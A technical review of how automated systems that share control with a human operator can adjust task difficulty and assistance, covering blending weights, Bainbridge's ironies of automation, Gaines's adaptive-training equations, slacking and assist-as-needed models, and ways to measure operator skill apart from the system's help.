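# Adjusting Task Difficulty for a Human Operator Who Shares Control with an Automated System

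## What can be adjusted when a person and a machine share control

In shared control, a person, called the operator, and an automated system act on the same task at the same time. A driver and a lane-keeping system both steer a car. A surgeon guides a cutting tool, and a robot arm resists when the tool strays outside the planned area. Someone in a powered wheelchair points it roughly at a doorway, and the chair's computer finds a path that misses the frame. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the term to the early 1970s and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Engineers then wanted robots to work in space, where signal delays and poor views of the remote site ruled out direct control and no robot was reliable enough to work alone.

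In traded control, by contrast, the operator and the system take turns having full control. Adaptive cruise control, for example, manages the car's speed and its distance to the car ahead until the driver has to step in. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) points out that trading suits work where handovers come with plenty of warning, because the operator can safely attend to something else in between. Trading works less well when handovers are frequent. The paper describes a trial in dense traffic on the expressways around Minneapolis, where drivers had to switch the cruise control off and on again whenever traffic slowed too far. The drivers preferred a shared alternative, a gas pedal that translated the gap to the car ahead into a force against the foot.

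Researchers disagree on exactly what counts as shared control. Hagenow and colleagues define it loosely as a person giving input to an intelligent robot, with the actions of both combining toward a common goal. Abbink and colleagues also require that either party be able to do the task alone under ideal circumstances. That rules out, for instance, a stability system that makes corrections faster than any pilot could. They apply this condition fairly flexibly, though, since they still count exoskeletons and intelligent wheelchairs.

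Hagenow and colleagues reviewed the use of shared control in 195 papers that three robotics venues published between 2020 and 2024. Assistive robots were the most common application, with 49 papers, followed by general manipulation (46) and medical robots (35). Thirty-two papers blended the operator's input with the system's, and 12 traded control. Testing was often limited, with fewer than two participants in 41 papers and a median of ten among studies with more than two.

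### The blending rule

Blending is the easiest form of sharing to write down:

combined command = α × system command + (1 − α) × operator command

The weight α (alpha) is the system's share of control. At 0 the operator is in sole command, and at 1 the system is.

Suppose a car is entering a bend. The system commands 10 degrees of steering and the driver commands 2. With α at 0.8, the wheels turn 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 degrees. With α at 0.2, they turn 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 degrees, so the car takes quite a different path even though the driver's command is the same.

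The same arithmetic gives how far the driver must steer to overrule the system. Suppose the system's 10 degrees came from a sensor fault and the correct angle is 2 degrees. With α at 0.2, the driver can get 2 degrees by centering the steering wheel. With α at 0.8, the driver would have to steer 30 degrees the other way, because 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. This is one reason Abbink and colleagues say that mixing inputs leaves the final authority with the machine. They add that mixing hides the machine's activity from the operator unless some other signal reveals it.

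Some designers address this problem by capping α. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a robot arm whose α rises with the robot's confidence in its guess about what the user wants, but never above 0.8, so that the user always keeps some control. The steering example suggests that the user can still have little control while α is at the cap. However, the robot continually recalculates its confidence, and α falls when the confidence does.

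Papers differ on whose weight α represents. *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues, 2021) gives the same equation with α as the operator's weight instead, so an α of 0.8 would turn the wheels 3.6 degrees. It also reserves "shared control" for designs in which a person sets the weight, and uses "shared autonomy" for those in which the system adjusts it automatically. Hagenow and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably, which is closer to how most people write.

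Many systems have no single α. Traded control amounts to an α that jumps between 0 and 1. Other designs split the task. For example, the person positions a robot's gripper while the robot controls its orientation or grip force. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) calls this scheme parallel. In haptic shared control ("haptic" means related to touch), the system applies a force to the steering wheel or joystick. The operator feels this force and can yield to it or push back. The designer tunes the force's strength or stiffness, which plays much the same role as α.

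### Changing the task or changing the help

If the driver in the bend is struggling, the task can be made easier or the assistance increased. Task difficulty is how demanding the job is before any help. A lower speed, a wider lane or less crosswind would reduce it for the driver. For someone who supervises drones, the change might be fewer drones, and for someone reaching with a robot arm, a larger target. Assistance is whatever the system does to make the operator's part easier. Increasing it means raising α, strengthening the guiding force or giving the system another subtask.

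Slowing the car and raising α can reduce the driver's errors by the same amount but leave the driver with very different jobs. In a slower car, the driver still does all the steering, and a command of 2 degrees still turns the wheels 2 degrees. With α at 0.8, the driver's commands have a fifth of their former effect. This difference matters particularly for training. Abbink and colleagues cite a warning from haptic guidance research that help of a fixed strength can harm learning, because the learner experiences a task that behaves differently from the real one.

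A simulator's designer can adjust both the task and the assistance. Wind, traffic and target size are settings in a program, and a crash harms no one. Li, Huegel and colleagues (2008), in *Progressive shared control for training in virtual environments*, call such environments "a safe and versatile practice medium" for manual control. In real operations, no one can change the wind or the position of a patient's artery, so assistance is often the only thing that can be adjusted. However, a driver can usually make the task easier by slowing down, and a control room with spare staff can pass some of an operator's drones to a colleague.

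### Performance now and performance later

Whether α should go up or down depends on the goal of the adjustment. One goal is good performance now with the system's help (assisted performance), and another is good performance by the operator later without that help (unassisted performance).

How much the system should help with a mistake depends on the goal. Suppose the system is instead right about the bend, which requires 10 degrees of steering, and the driver's 2 is a beginner's mistake. If the goal is to stay on the road now, α should be high. At 0.8, the steering falls short by only 1.6 degrees, but the beginner sees the car go nearly where it should despite a bad error. If the goal is for the beginner to take the bend next month with the system switched off, there is a case for lowering α to 0.2 so that the car visibly runs wide. An instructor can do this in a simulator, and can also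 lower the speed to keep the lesson manageable, but it would be reckless on a real road.

Experiments are needed to show whether people learn more from a visible mistake than from a corrected one, but the worry that correction hinders learning is reasonable. Abbink and colleagues note that extra feedback during training can improve performance temporarily but hamper long-term retention, and Li and colleagues caution that shared control may be detrimental for teaching manual skills.

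Most recent engineering work pursues the first goal. Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) write in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* that excessive automation can reduce human agency, while too little assistance can leave the person unable to meet performance or safety demands. Both concerns are about the task at hand. Hagenow and colleagues sorted their 195 papers by the main benefit to the human: better input in 111, less input in 43, less demand on the person's time in 31, and more output per person in 10. None of the four categories is about what the person can do afterwards.

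For some operators, completing the task matters more than being able to do it unassisted. A person with permanent paralysis who steers a wheelchair by brain signals needs to get through the door, and may have no ability to do so without assistance. In rehabilitation after an injury, the goal is to regain unassisted movement, and assistance is usually reduced as the patient relearns it.

### Workload, lost skill and losing track

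The usual reason to help an operator during a task is workload. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed the research and found no universally accepted definition of workload. A workable one is the demand a task places on the operator relative to the operator's capacity. The same landing in gusty wind may therefore be routine for a veteran and far too much for a student.

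Overload is workload high enough to degrade performance, but an operator can get close to it without performing worse. *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data*, a study of people piloting swarms of drones, describes an in-between state in which the operator keeps performance up through very high mental effort, usually not for long. An operator with a perfect score may therefore have no spare capacity. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* links undemanding tasks to boredom, low vigilance and more errors, so making the job easier does not always help the operator.

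Too much help can cause two other problems, which are easy to confuse because either can lead to a bad takeover. Deskilling is a lasting loss of unassisted ability through lack of practice. The out-of-the-loop problem is a slow or poor takeover by an operator who has lost track of the situation, and it can happen even when the operator's skills are intact.

Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, define the loop by physical control and monitoring. A driver who steers and monitors the situation is in the loop, one who only monitors while the car steers is on the loop, and one who has stopped monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. They treat these as levels of engagement along a continuum. A system that steers but keeps feeding forces back to the driver's hands would keep the driver partly in the loop, which is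 a point in favor of haptic designs.

The two problems differ in whether extra time helps. A driver who has lost track of what is happening may take over well after a minute to look around, but a driver who has lost the skill will still steer badly, however long they look.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of why help can backfire. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human, who watches the machine and takes over when it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgment of how much to move a control and when. An operator who was once an expert may be inexperienced after years of monitoring.

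According to Bainbridge, an expert moves a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a rusty operator overshoots, waits to see what happened, corrects, and may set the whole process swinging around its target. The corrections add to the workload, and it becomes hard to tell whether odd readings come from the original fault or from the operator's own clumsiness. A takeover usually happens because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average, but automation tends to produce the opposite.

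Knowledge also fades without use, because people best recall what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that plants in the early 1980s relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. This argument is based on earlier studies and on how plants work, and includes no measurements of decline over time. Field evidence of skill loss comes from medicine, aviation and driving.

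Bainbridge also distinguished losing skill from losing track of the process. Manual operators, Bainbridge noted, sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. This helped them catch up on the process, but it would not restore lost skill. To maintain skill, Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was not possible. However, nobody can program a simulator with faults that nobody has anticipated. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

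The argument is about operators who have stopped controlling altogether, so it applies only partly to shared control. A driver whose commands carry a weight of 0.2 still gets some practice at steering, but in a car that mostly steers itself. It is not obvious how much that practice helps when α drops to 0.

One solution might be to help only when the operator needs it. Bainbridge reports an early version, a 1979 study by Chu and Rouse in which a computer took over some of the operator's decisions once enough tasks were waiting. The threshold was one task if the operator was also controlling by hand and three if an autopilot was in control. Researchers now call this adaptive automation, which changes its own share of the work according to the operator's performance or state, or the situation. In adaptable automation, the operator makes the change. The trigger is the measurement and threshold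 that set off an adjustment, here the length of the queue. Bainbridge also passed on a caution from related work by Enstrom and Rouse that the operator must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the two will be like a human team whose members are unsure who is responsible for what.

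## Theory: the adjustment rule as a feedback loop

The computer in Chu and Rouse's study either took over some decisions or left them all to the operator, depending on the length of the queue. Ten years earlier, in 1969, the human-factors researcher Charles Kelley had described a more gradual kind of adjustment for use in training. His scheme holds a trainee's performance constant by varying the difficulty of the task, just as a thermostat holds a room's temperature constant by varying the heating.

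The scheme has four parts. Suppose a student pilot in a simulator is trying to hold a glide path in gusty wind. The adaptive variable, the feature of the task that changes, is the strength of the gusts. The performance measure might be the student's average distance from the path over the last 30 seconds. The error standard is the average distance the instructor wants to see, say 10 meters. The adaptive logic is the rule that connects them, which strengthens the gusts when the student averages less than 10 meters and weakens them when the student averages more.

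Under this rule the student's error will average about 10 meters both on the first day and a month later, so progress has to be measured by how much stronger the gusts have become. Lintern and Gopher (1977), in *Adaptive Training of Perceptual Motor Skills*, define the amount of learning as the change in the adaptive variable, which here is the strength of the gusts. The scheme assumes that people learn a demanding task more efficiently when its difficulty matches their current ability. Lintern and Gopher call this assumption "intuitively appealing" and review the experiments to find out whether it holds.

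One reason it might hold, from Gaines (1972), *The learning of perceptual-motor skills by men and machines*, is that beginners create a different situation from the one they need to master. Operators in Gaines's task pressed buttons to keep a spot in the center of a screen. In the hardest version, a press changed the spot's acceleration, not its position, and a beginner sends the spot racing from edge to edge. What the beginner learns about a spot stuck at the edge is of little use near the center, and may even do harm. An easier version keeps the spot near the center, where the beginner can learn the skill the task requires.

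Gaines uses learning to ride a bicycle to illustrate three kinds of training. In fixed training, the teacher just hands over the bicycle. In open-loop training, the teacher starts every learner on a downhill slope for the first few attempts. In feedback training, which Kelley's scheme uses, the teacher chooses the conditions according to how each learner is doing.

### Gaines's equations

It was not obvious that such a loop would settle. Gaines (1967), in *Automated Feedback Trainers for Perceptual-Motor Skills*, found no earlier study of a stable automatic loop for training. Jex had built similar loops to test operators, without success. Hudson's trainer had tied the difficulty directly to the current error, so the trainee had no particular level of error to return to. Hudson suggested adjusting the difficulty until the error reached a desired level, and Gaines did this.

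Gaines's analysis needs two equations:

dδ/dt = −h²(e − e₀)

f(e − e₀) + g² de/dt = δ − A

Here e is the operator's average error, e₀ is the error standard (the error tolerated), δ (delta) is the difficulty of the task, and A is the operator's ability. Gaines writes α for ability, but this report uses A because α already stands for the system's share of control. Ability and difficulty share a scale, so an operator with an ability of 60 has an average error of e₀ at a difficulty of 60.

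The top line is the adjustment rule. Difficulty rises while the error is below the standard and falls while it is above, and h sets how fast. The bottom line describes the operator. If the task stays too hard by some amount, the error settles above the standard by that amount divided by f. The g² term makes the change in error gradual, because the spot's swings take time to build up when the task gets harder and to die away when it gets easier.

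According to the rule, e − e₀ equals −(1/h²) dδ/dt. Substituting this into the operator's equation removes the error and leaves only difficulty and ability:

(g²/h²) d²δ/dt² + (f/h²) dδ/dt + δ = A

The same equation describes a weight on a damped spring. Its natural frequency, at which it would swing without damping, is h/g, and its damping ratio is f/(2gh). The difficulty overshoots the operator's ability before settling if the ratio is below 1, but not if it is 1 or more.

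Once everything has stopped changing, the equation reduces to δ = A. The difficulty then matches the operator's level, and an instructor can use it as a test score. Gaines points out that this score separates operators better than a test of fixed difficulty, on which either the good operators all have similarly small errors or the poor ones all have the maximum error.

### Fast rules and slow rules

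The designer chooses h. To show its effect, this example uses f = g = 1 and a time unit of 10 seconds. After a sudden change in difficulty, the error then moves about 63% of the way to its new level in 10 seconds. Suppose the difficulty has settled at 40 when the operator figures out how the controls work, and ability jumps to 60.

| h | Damping ratio | Overshoot | Time to cover half the change | Time to settle within 2% | Lag behind steady improvement |
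|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 16% | 13 seconds | 80 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 0.5 | 1 | none | 34 seconds | 2 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 0.25 | 2 | none | 115 seconds | 10 minutes | 160 seconds |

With h at 1, the difficulty passes 60 while the error is still below the standard, because the error takes time to respond to changes in difficulty. The rule therefore keeps raising the difficulty, which is at about 63 by the time the error reaches the standard. The difficulty then falls slightly below 60 before it settles. Someone adjusting a shower with a long pipe can overshoot in the same way, because the water takes time to change temperature.

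With h at 0.25, the difficulty never exceeds 60, but it takes nearly two minutes to get halfway to 60. It also lags behind a steadily improving operator by f/h², which is 160 seconds here.

That lag is trivial for a trainee who improves over weeks, but it matters more when ability falls. If an operator tires quickly and their ability drops from 60 to 40, the slow rule leaves the task still 10 points too hard nearly two minutes later. An engine failure may overwhelm a pilot within seconds, and even the fast rule takes 13 seconds to remove half the excess difficulty. A rule that responds only after errors occur is therefore poorly suited to sudden emergencies, however fast it is.

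An h of 0.5 looks like the best compromise, but the designer would have to know f and g to find it. These differ between operators, and in Gaines's analysis they also vary with the error and the difficulty. Even when the task suits the operator, the measured error swings around the standard, because a moving spot never stays at exactly the tolerated distance from the center. The rule passes some of this swing on to the difficulty as a ripple proportional to h², so lowering h from 1 to 0.25 makes the ripple 16 times smaller. Gaines concluded that a small h keeps the adjustment well damped and free of most of this ripple.

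In the worst case, f is 0 and the error keeps growing for as long as the task is even slightly too hard. The damping ratio is then 0, so the difficulty swings up and down forever. Gaines produced wide swings in difficulty by replacing the operator with a linear automatic controller, whose corrections are strictly proportional to what it measures. People's corrections are more irregular, and a spot under human control tends to settle into a swing whose size grows with the difficulty. This makes f large enough to damp the swings in difficulty. The difficulty settled when Gaines connected skilled pilots or simple automatic controllers that switch fully one way or the other.

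The trainer that Gaines built, and later used in an experiment with 72 operators, was slow. It ran difficulty D from 0 to 1 according to the following rule, with time in seconds and the error E in volts, up to a maximum of 9:

dD/dt = (3 − |E|)/640

A perfect operator would need 213 seconds to get from the easiest task to the hardest. An operator with the maximum error would go from the hardest back to the easiest in 107 seconds, so the difficulty could fall twice as fast as it could rise. The standard was also lenient in a way that may have discouraged operators. Gaines explains that operators were told to keep the spot within marks at 2 volts, but the trainer held the average error at 3 volts. The task therefore got harder for anyone who followed the instructions, until the spot was on average outside the marks.

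### Steps, dead bands and separate thresholds

Many systems change the difficulty in steps instead of continuously. Lintern and Gopher list the choices the designer must then make: how large the steps are, how long to measure performance before each decision, how well the trainee must perform to move up, and whether the trainee can move back down.

A rule that changes the difficulty in fixed steps can oscillate even when the operator does not change. For example, suppose an operator touches targets with a remote-controlled arm, and their average error grows by 1 centimeter with every 10 points of difficulty. The rule raises the difficulty by 10 points when the error is below 1.0 centimeter and lowers it by 10 points when the error is above 1.5 centimeters. At a difficulty of 50, the error is 0.9 centimeters, so the rule raises the difficulty to 60. The error there is 1.9 centimeters, so the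 rule lowers the difficulty back to 50, and the cycle repeats for the rest of the session.

The solution is to set the thresholds further apart. If the rule lowers the difficulty only when the error is above 2.2 centimeters, the difficulty stays at 60. The range between the thresholds, in which the rule does nothing, is called a dead band, and it has to be wider than the change in error that one step produces. A dead band also gives the operator fewer changes to get used to, a burden that experiments on frequent switching have tried to measure. However, the rule ignores real changes inside the band, so it doesn't make the task easier for an operator whose error creeps up from 1.1 to 2.1 centimeters.

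The measurement interval involves a similar trade-off. With a short interval, one lucky or unlucky minute can determine the next step. Taking four times as many independent readings halves the random scatter, but the operator then waits four times as long for help. If the interval ends before the error has finished responding to the last step, the rule will add another step that the operator did not need, and overshoot for the same reason as a continuous rule with a large h.

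The steps up and down can differ in size. If difficulty rises one unit after each success and drops one after each failure, it settles around the level where the operator succeeds half the time. If it still rises one unit after each success but drops three after each failure, it settles around the level where the operator succeeds 75% of the time, because three small rises balance one large drop. Making the steps down larger therefore suits tasks in which failure is costly or demoralizing.

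Some adjustment rules can make the task harder but never easier. Lintern and Gopher describe a 1973 experiment by Crooks in which trainees under such a rule learned more efficiently than trainees whose task could also get easier. Lintern and Gopher doubted that this result would generalize, in part because the one-way rule was no better than training without any adaptation. A one-way rule makes some sense for a learner, whose occasional bad spell is weak evidence of ability. In real operations, though, it cannot make the task easier when the operator is tired.

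Theory was of little help to designers in choosing values. Lintern and Gopher found no clear principles for how quickly trainees should advance, and thought designers would have to work out the rate by trial and error.

### When the operator does less because the system does more

Gaines's trainer made the task easier partly by adding feedback that steadied the simulated craft. An engineer could also describe that feedback as an assistant that steadies the craft for the operator. In this case, making the task easier is hard to distinguish from giving more help, and the same equations can describe a rule that adjusts α, with less help replacing more difficulty.

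Gaines's analysis treats ability as a number that the rule cannot affect, but an operator who receives help may try less hard. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, use the term "Slacking Hypothesis" for the worry that this could reduce recovery. They cite people with spinal cord injuries who used 60% less energy when a robot moved their legs through a fairly rigid pattern than when therapists assisted them by hand. They also cite stroke patients who let a robot do more of the work of lifting their arm.

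Slacking need not be deliberate. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (2026) defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the movement error is small. A common explanation is that the nervous system constantly balances error against effort. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* (2013), a review of computational models, calls this kind of model a greedy optimizer.

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, put the idea into an equation for a person walking on a treadmill:

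next muscle force = f_H × last muscle force − g_H × last error

The minus sign means the person pushes against the error. The forgetting factor f_H is less than 1, so when there is no error, the force shrinks with every step. Emken and colleagues used an average f_H of 0.76 from ten people. At that value, if a robot kept a walker's steps free of error, the walker's force would fall to about a quarter of its original level after five steps.

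### Assist-as-needed with forgetting

The usual remedy, known as assist-as-needed, is to give help when the error is large and withdraw it when the error is small. Emken and colleagues derived a version of this rule. They created an artificial impairment in ten healthy people by attaching a robot to the lower left leg and having it push the leg upward during each swing, with a peak force of about 6% of body weight. The same robot could help by pushing down. The researchers then looked for the rule that minimizes a weighted sum of the squared step-height error and the squared helping force, which penalizes help as well as error.

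The resulting rule resembles the walker's equation. The robot's next force is its last force times a forgetting factor f_R, plus a correction for the last error and a term for the known impairment. As long as the penalty on the robot's help is positive, f_R is smaller than the walker's forgetting factor, f_H. With the values in the study, f_R is 0.40, so when there is no error, the robot drops 60% of its force from one step to the next, while the walker drops 24%.

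A simpler example shows why the robot should withdraw faster than the person. Two partners need to contribute a total of 1, perhaps to lift an arm:

next contribution = forgetting factor × last contribution + 0.2 × error

error = 1 − operator's contribution − system's contribution

The operator's forgetting factor is 0.9. A contribution stops changing when the amount forgotten equals the amount added, so the operator settles at 0.2 × error ÷ 0.1, or twice the error. A system with a factor of 0.8 settles at 0.2 × error ÷ 0.2, or exactly the error. The two contributions and the error must add up to 1, so the error is 0.25. Other factors give the following results:

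| System's forgetting factor | Operator's contribution | System's contribution | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no system | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A system that never withdraws help ends up doing the whole task. It keeps adding force until no error remains, and the operator then has no reason to contribute.

The error can fall even as the operator contributes less, so the error alone is a misleading measure of progress. Suppose the system with a factor of 1 joins an operator who has been working alone. After 20 attempts, the error has fallen from 0.33 to 0.08, and the operator's contribution has fallen from 0.67 to 0.30. After 50 attempts, the error is 0.02 and the operator contributes 0.08. If the system then fails, the error jumps to 0.92.

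The pair is stable throughout, meaning that the numbers settle to steady values. A designer who checks only for the oscillation that concerned Gaines would miss the problem. Emken and colleagues also distinguish stability from learning. With a robot factor above the human one, the pair can be stable, but the person does not learn to overcome the impairment. To test this, they gave four participants a robot factor of 0.90, and they concluded that the robot must relax its help faster than the person relaxes theirs.

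At least in the simple example, the effect of missing this requirement is gradual. With equal factors of 0.9, the operator and the system each contribute 0.4. A slightly lower system factor increases the operator's share and a slightly higher one increases the system's, but there is no sudden change until the factor reaches 1. Any help that responds to error causes some slacking. Even a well-chosen factor of 0.8 reduces the operator's contribution from 0.67 to 0.50.

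Tolerating some error can have the same effect as forgetting. If the system keeps a factor of 1 but adds help only when the error exceeds 0.25, and removes help when the error is smaller, the operator and system settle at the same point as with a factor of 0.8: 0.50 from the operator, 0.25 from the system and an error of 0.25. This applies Gaines's rule to help. Some real systems use a factor of 1. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer give the example of MIT-MANUS, a robot for arm therapy after a stroke. Such a robot need not take over, provided that good performance actively reduces its help.

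Forgetting alone also never removes the help completely, because there is always some error to respond to, partly from normal variation between steps. Emken and colleagues therefore added a dead band that extended three standard deviations to either side of each walker's usual step height, enough to cover 99.7% of ordinary variation. Well inside the band, the robot ignores the error and its force shrinks with each step. At a factor of 0.40, about 1% of the force is left after five steps. With the dead band, the help faded to zero even though people's steps still varied.

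### How well the slacking model fits people

Some patient data are consistent with the model. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* (2026) describes work by Casadio and Sanguineti, who fitted a similar equation to data from a clinical study and estimated how much each patient slacked. Patients who slacked more recovered less movement. This is a correlation, so patients who were recovering poorly for other reasons may have put in less effort as a result.

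Other studies looked for slacking and did not find it. *Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training* (2013) tested a robot that helped stroke survivors and healthy people lift their feet. The researchers expected both groups to come to rely on the help, as the forgetting model predicts, but neither did. The patients could see how well they had done after each step, which may have kept them trying. The healthy group mostly could not, but their longest stretch of continuous help was only 50 steps, perhaps too short for reliance to develop. In *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* (2016), the robot's help did not increase over five trials, as it should have if the patients were slacking. However, that study had only two patients, and an assist-as-needed rule is supposed to prevent slacking.

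Engineers are still working on the rule. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* (2026) proposes a version that bases its help on predictions of what will happen next.

### What the models assume about people

Both kinds of model treat the operator as a simple mechanism. Gaines's equations assume that a higher setting always makes the task harder, which is not true of every setting. Lintern and Gopher note that a control's gain, the amount of movement it produces for a given push, makes tracking difficult when it is very high or very low. If a designer treats higher gain as more difficult, and a trainee is struggling because the gain is already too low, the rule will lower it further. This increases the trainee's error, so the rule lowers the gain again.

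The equations also assume that difficulty does not affect the operator's ability, although the purpose of training is to change that ability. Gaines's analysis showed that the difficulty would follow the operator, but it does not predict whether the operator will learn. Gaines also had computer programs learn the task, and one of them quickly reached a high level of difficulty and then slowly got worse. A program cannot get tired or bored, so Gaines suspected that its own learning had changed the situation it was learning from.

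A more practical problem is that a small error does not always mean that the task is easy. A rule based on error alone would give more drones to a pilot who was only just keeping up through extreme effort. It would also let an operator make the task easier by performing badly on purpose. In Gaines's trainer, leaving the spot at the edge of the screen would have lowered the difficulty from its maximum to zero in under two minutes.

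In the slacking model, effort depends only on the last effort and the last error, which leaves out instructions, pride and fear of falling. The model also uses averages, although people vary widely. The average human forgetting factor was 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A person two standard deviations below the average would have a factor of 0.34, and so would reduce their effort faster than a robot with a factor of 0.40 reduces its help. Emken and colleagues also stress that their experiment was not rehabilitation. Healthy people were adapting to a push on the leg, which may or may not resemble recovery from a stroke.

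The model also doesn't include any lasting skill that a person could lose. When the system in the simple example fails after 50 attempts, the operator's contribution climbs from 0.08 back to 0.57 within five attempts, and to 0.65 within ten. The operator had been putting in less effort but had not lost any skill. Those few bad attempts may be harmless for someone practicing an arm movement, but a driver whose system fails on a bend has only one attempt.

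## Measurement studies: separating the operator's skill from the system's help

A system that lowers α as an operator improves first has to detect the improvement. The obvious measure is how well the task is going, but that also depends on how hard the task is and how much the system helps. A simple formula, with every quantity between 0 and 1, shows the problem:

performance = 1 − D × (1 − α) × (1 − skill)

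D is the difficulty of the task. When D is 1 and α is 0, performance equals skill.

Suppose D is 1 and an operator with a skill of 0.4 works with a system at an α of 0.5. Together they score 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. An operator with a skill of 0.7 and no help would also score 0.7, and so would the first operator working alone on a task half as difficult. A rule based only on the score would treat all three cases alike. If it treated a score of 0.7 as proof that an operator can manage alone, it would be correct for the second operator, but the first would drop to 0.4 on the full task without help.

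The system could use its value of α to calculate the operator's skill from the score, but this magnifies errors. With this formula, an error of 0.05 in the score becomes an error of 0.1 in the estimated skill when α is 0.5, and 0.25 when α is 0.8. When α is 1, the score contains no information about the operator. The calculation also assumes that people try equally hard with and without help, so an operator who tries less hard with help would seem less skilled than they are.

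In practice, too, help hides differences in skill. *A Reactive performance-based Shared Control Framework for Assistive Robotic Manipulators* (2023) compared how well people controlled a robot arm with each hand. Shared control significantly reduced the gap in performance between a person's two hands. The system is meant to do this by helping most where people need it most, but an assessor who saw only the assisted scores would underestimate how much the hands differ in skill.

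If a system gives weaker operators more help, the amount of help might measure their skill. *Online User Assessment for Minimal Intervention During Task-Based Robotic Assistance* (2018) tested this on 18 people, using a controller that rejected unhelpful inputs. People's success rate in 30 unassisted trials correlated only weakly with how often the controller later rejected their inputs (−0.14, or about 2% of the variation). *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (2019) reports much stronger correlations between rejections and performance within the same trial. The rejection rate therefore seems to reflect how the current attempt is going more than how skilled the person is.

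### Switching the help off

The most direct remedy is to have the system set α to 0 for a few trials at a fixed difficulty, so that the operator works unassisted. In the example, this gives the correct skill values of 0.4 and 0.7.

In a simulator, the only drawback of a probe is the time it takes, which can be long. Suppose each trial is a success or a failure, and one operator succeeds 40% of the time and another 70%. After ten trials each, the standard error of the difference is about 21 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the 30-point gap. After 30 trials each, the standard error is about 12 points.

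On a real road, a probe also withdraws help from a driver who may need it. A designer could limit probes to straight, empty stretches, but the probes would then measure only how well the driver handles those.

Another remedy is to compare assisted with unassisted runs, which measures both the operator's skill and the benefit of the system's help. For the first operator in the example, the benefit is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The training method Proximal State Nudging relies on an estimate of this difference.

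Such comparisons are difficult mainly because people improve between runs. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a person who controlled a robot at home with muscle signals. The person's time on a cup task fell by about 33 seconds per day without help and by about 55 seconds per day when the robot aligned itself automatically. If researchers tested this person without help on Monday and with help on Thursday, practice alone could account for about 100 seconds of the apparent benefit.

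Researchers can account for practice effects by varying the order of the runs or by checking how much people improved with practice. *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (2024) measured practice effects in people who balanced a simulated device alone and with AI assistants, and found too little improvement from practice to explain the differences between conditions.

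People also need practice working with an assistant. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people controlled a two-armed robot remotely. During the first task, both assisted groups reported more mental and physical workload than the unassisted group. The paper suggests that people may work against an assistant until they get used to the shifts in control. A single early comparison can therefore make assistance look worse than it would after a few sessions.

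### Inferring skill from how the operator flies

A system that estimates skill while it helps can avoid repeated probes. Byeon, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic-Skill-Level-Based Shared Control for Human Training in Urban Air Mobility Scenario*, did this for novices who flew a simulated multirotor aircraft between two buildings, through six waypoints. Two experts first flew the course many times to establish an average path and how much experts vary at each point along it.

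The system measures a novice's distance from the average path in units of the experts' variation. For example, if experts typically vary by half a meter near a building and by 3 meters in open air, a novice who is 3 meters off the path is six units away near the building but only one unit away in the open. This avoids penalizing novices for deviations that experts also make.

Each novice also flew the course ten times without help so that the system could learn their habits. During training, it predicted where the novice would be two seconds later at an α of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. (The paper uses α for the human's weight, so these values are converted.) The system chose the lowest α that gave the novice a better than even chance of staying within the experts' largest deviation. It waited at least three seconds between changes to α.

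This approach is safer than repeated probes because help remains available, but it takes a lot of work to set up. It requires expert demonstrations and ten unassisted flights of up to three minutes each from every novice.

The estimate also doesn't fully separate skill from help. After each training flight, the system added that flight to its model of the novice and dropped the oldest. The model is based on the aircraft's path, which the system partly controls whenever α is above 0. By the tenth training flight, nine of the ten flights in the model were training flights with help available. Difficulty also affects the estimate. The system gave more help on the curved middle part of the course, which some participants found harder, so a novice's estimated skill depends on their position.

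The experiment divided 40 novices into three groups. Ten practiced without help, 15 used the skill-based system, and 15 used a simpler system that blocked inputs pointing away from the assistant's. All groups made ten unassisted flights, ten training flights and five final unassisted flights. The skill-based group improved the most on several measures, but the differences in improvement between groups were not significant for distance from the expert path (p = 0.42) or distance from the waypoints (p = 0.44). Estimated learning rates differed significantly only on the final approach, where the skill-based group learned faster than the group without help. These results are weak evidence that the skill-based help taught people more. The final flights came after only a five-minute break, so they do not show how much people retained.

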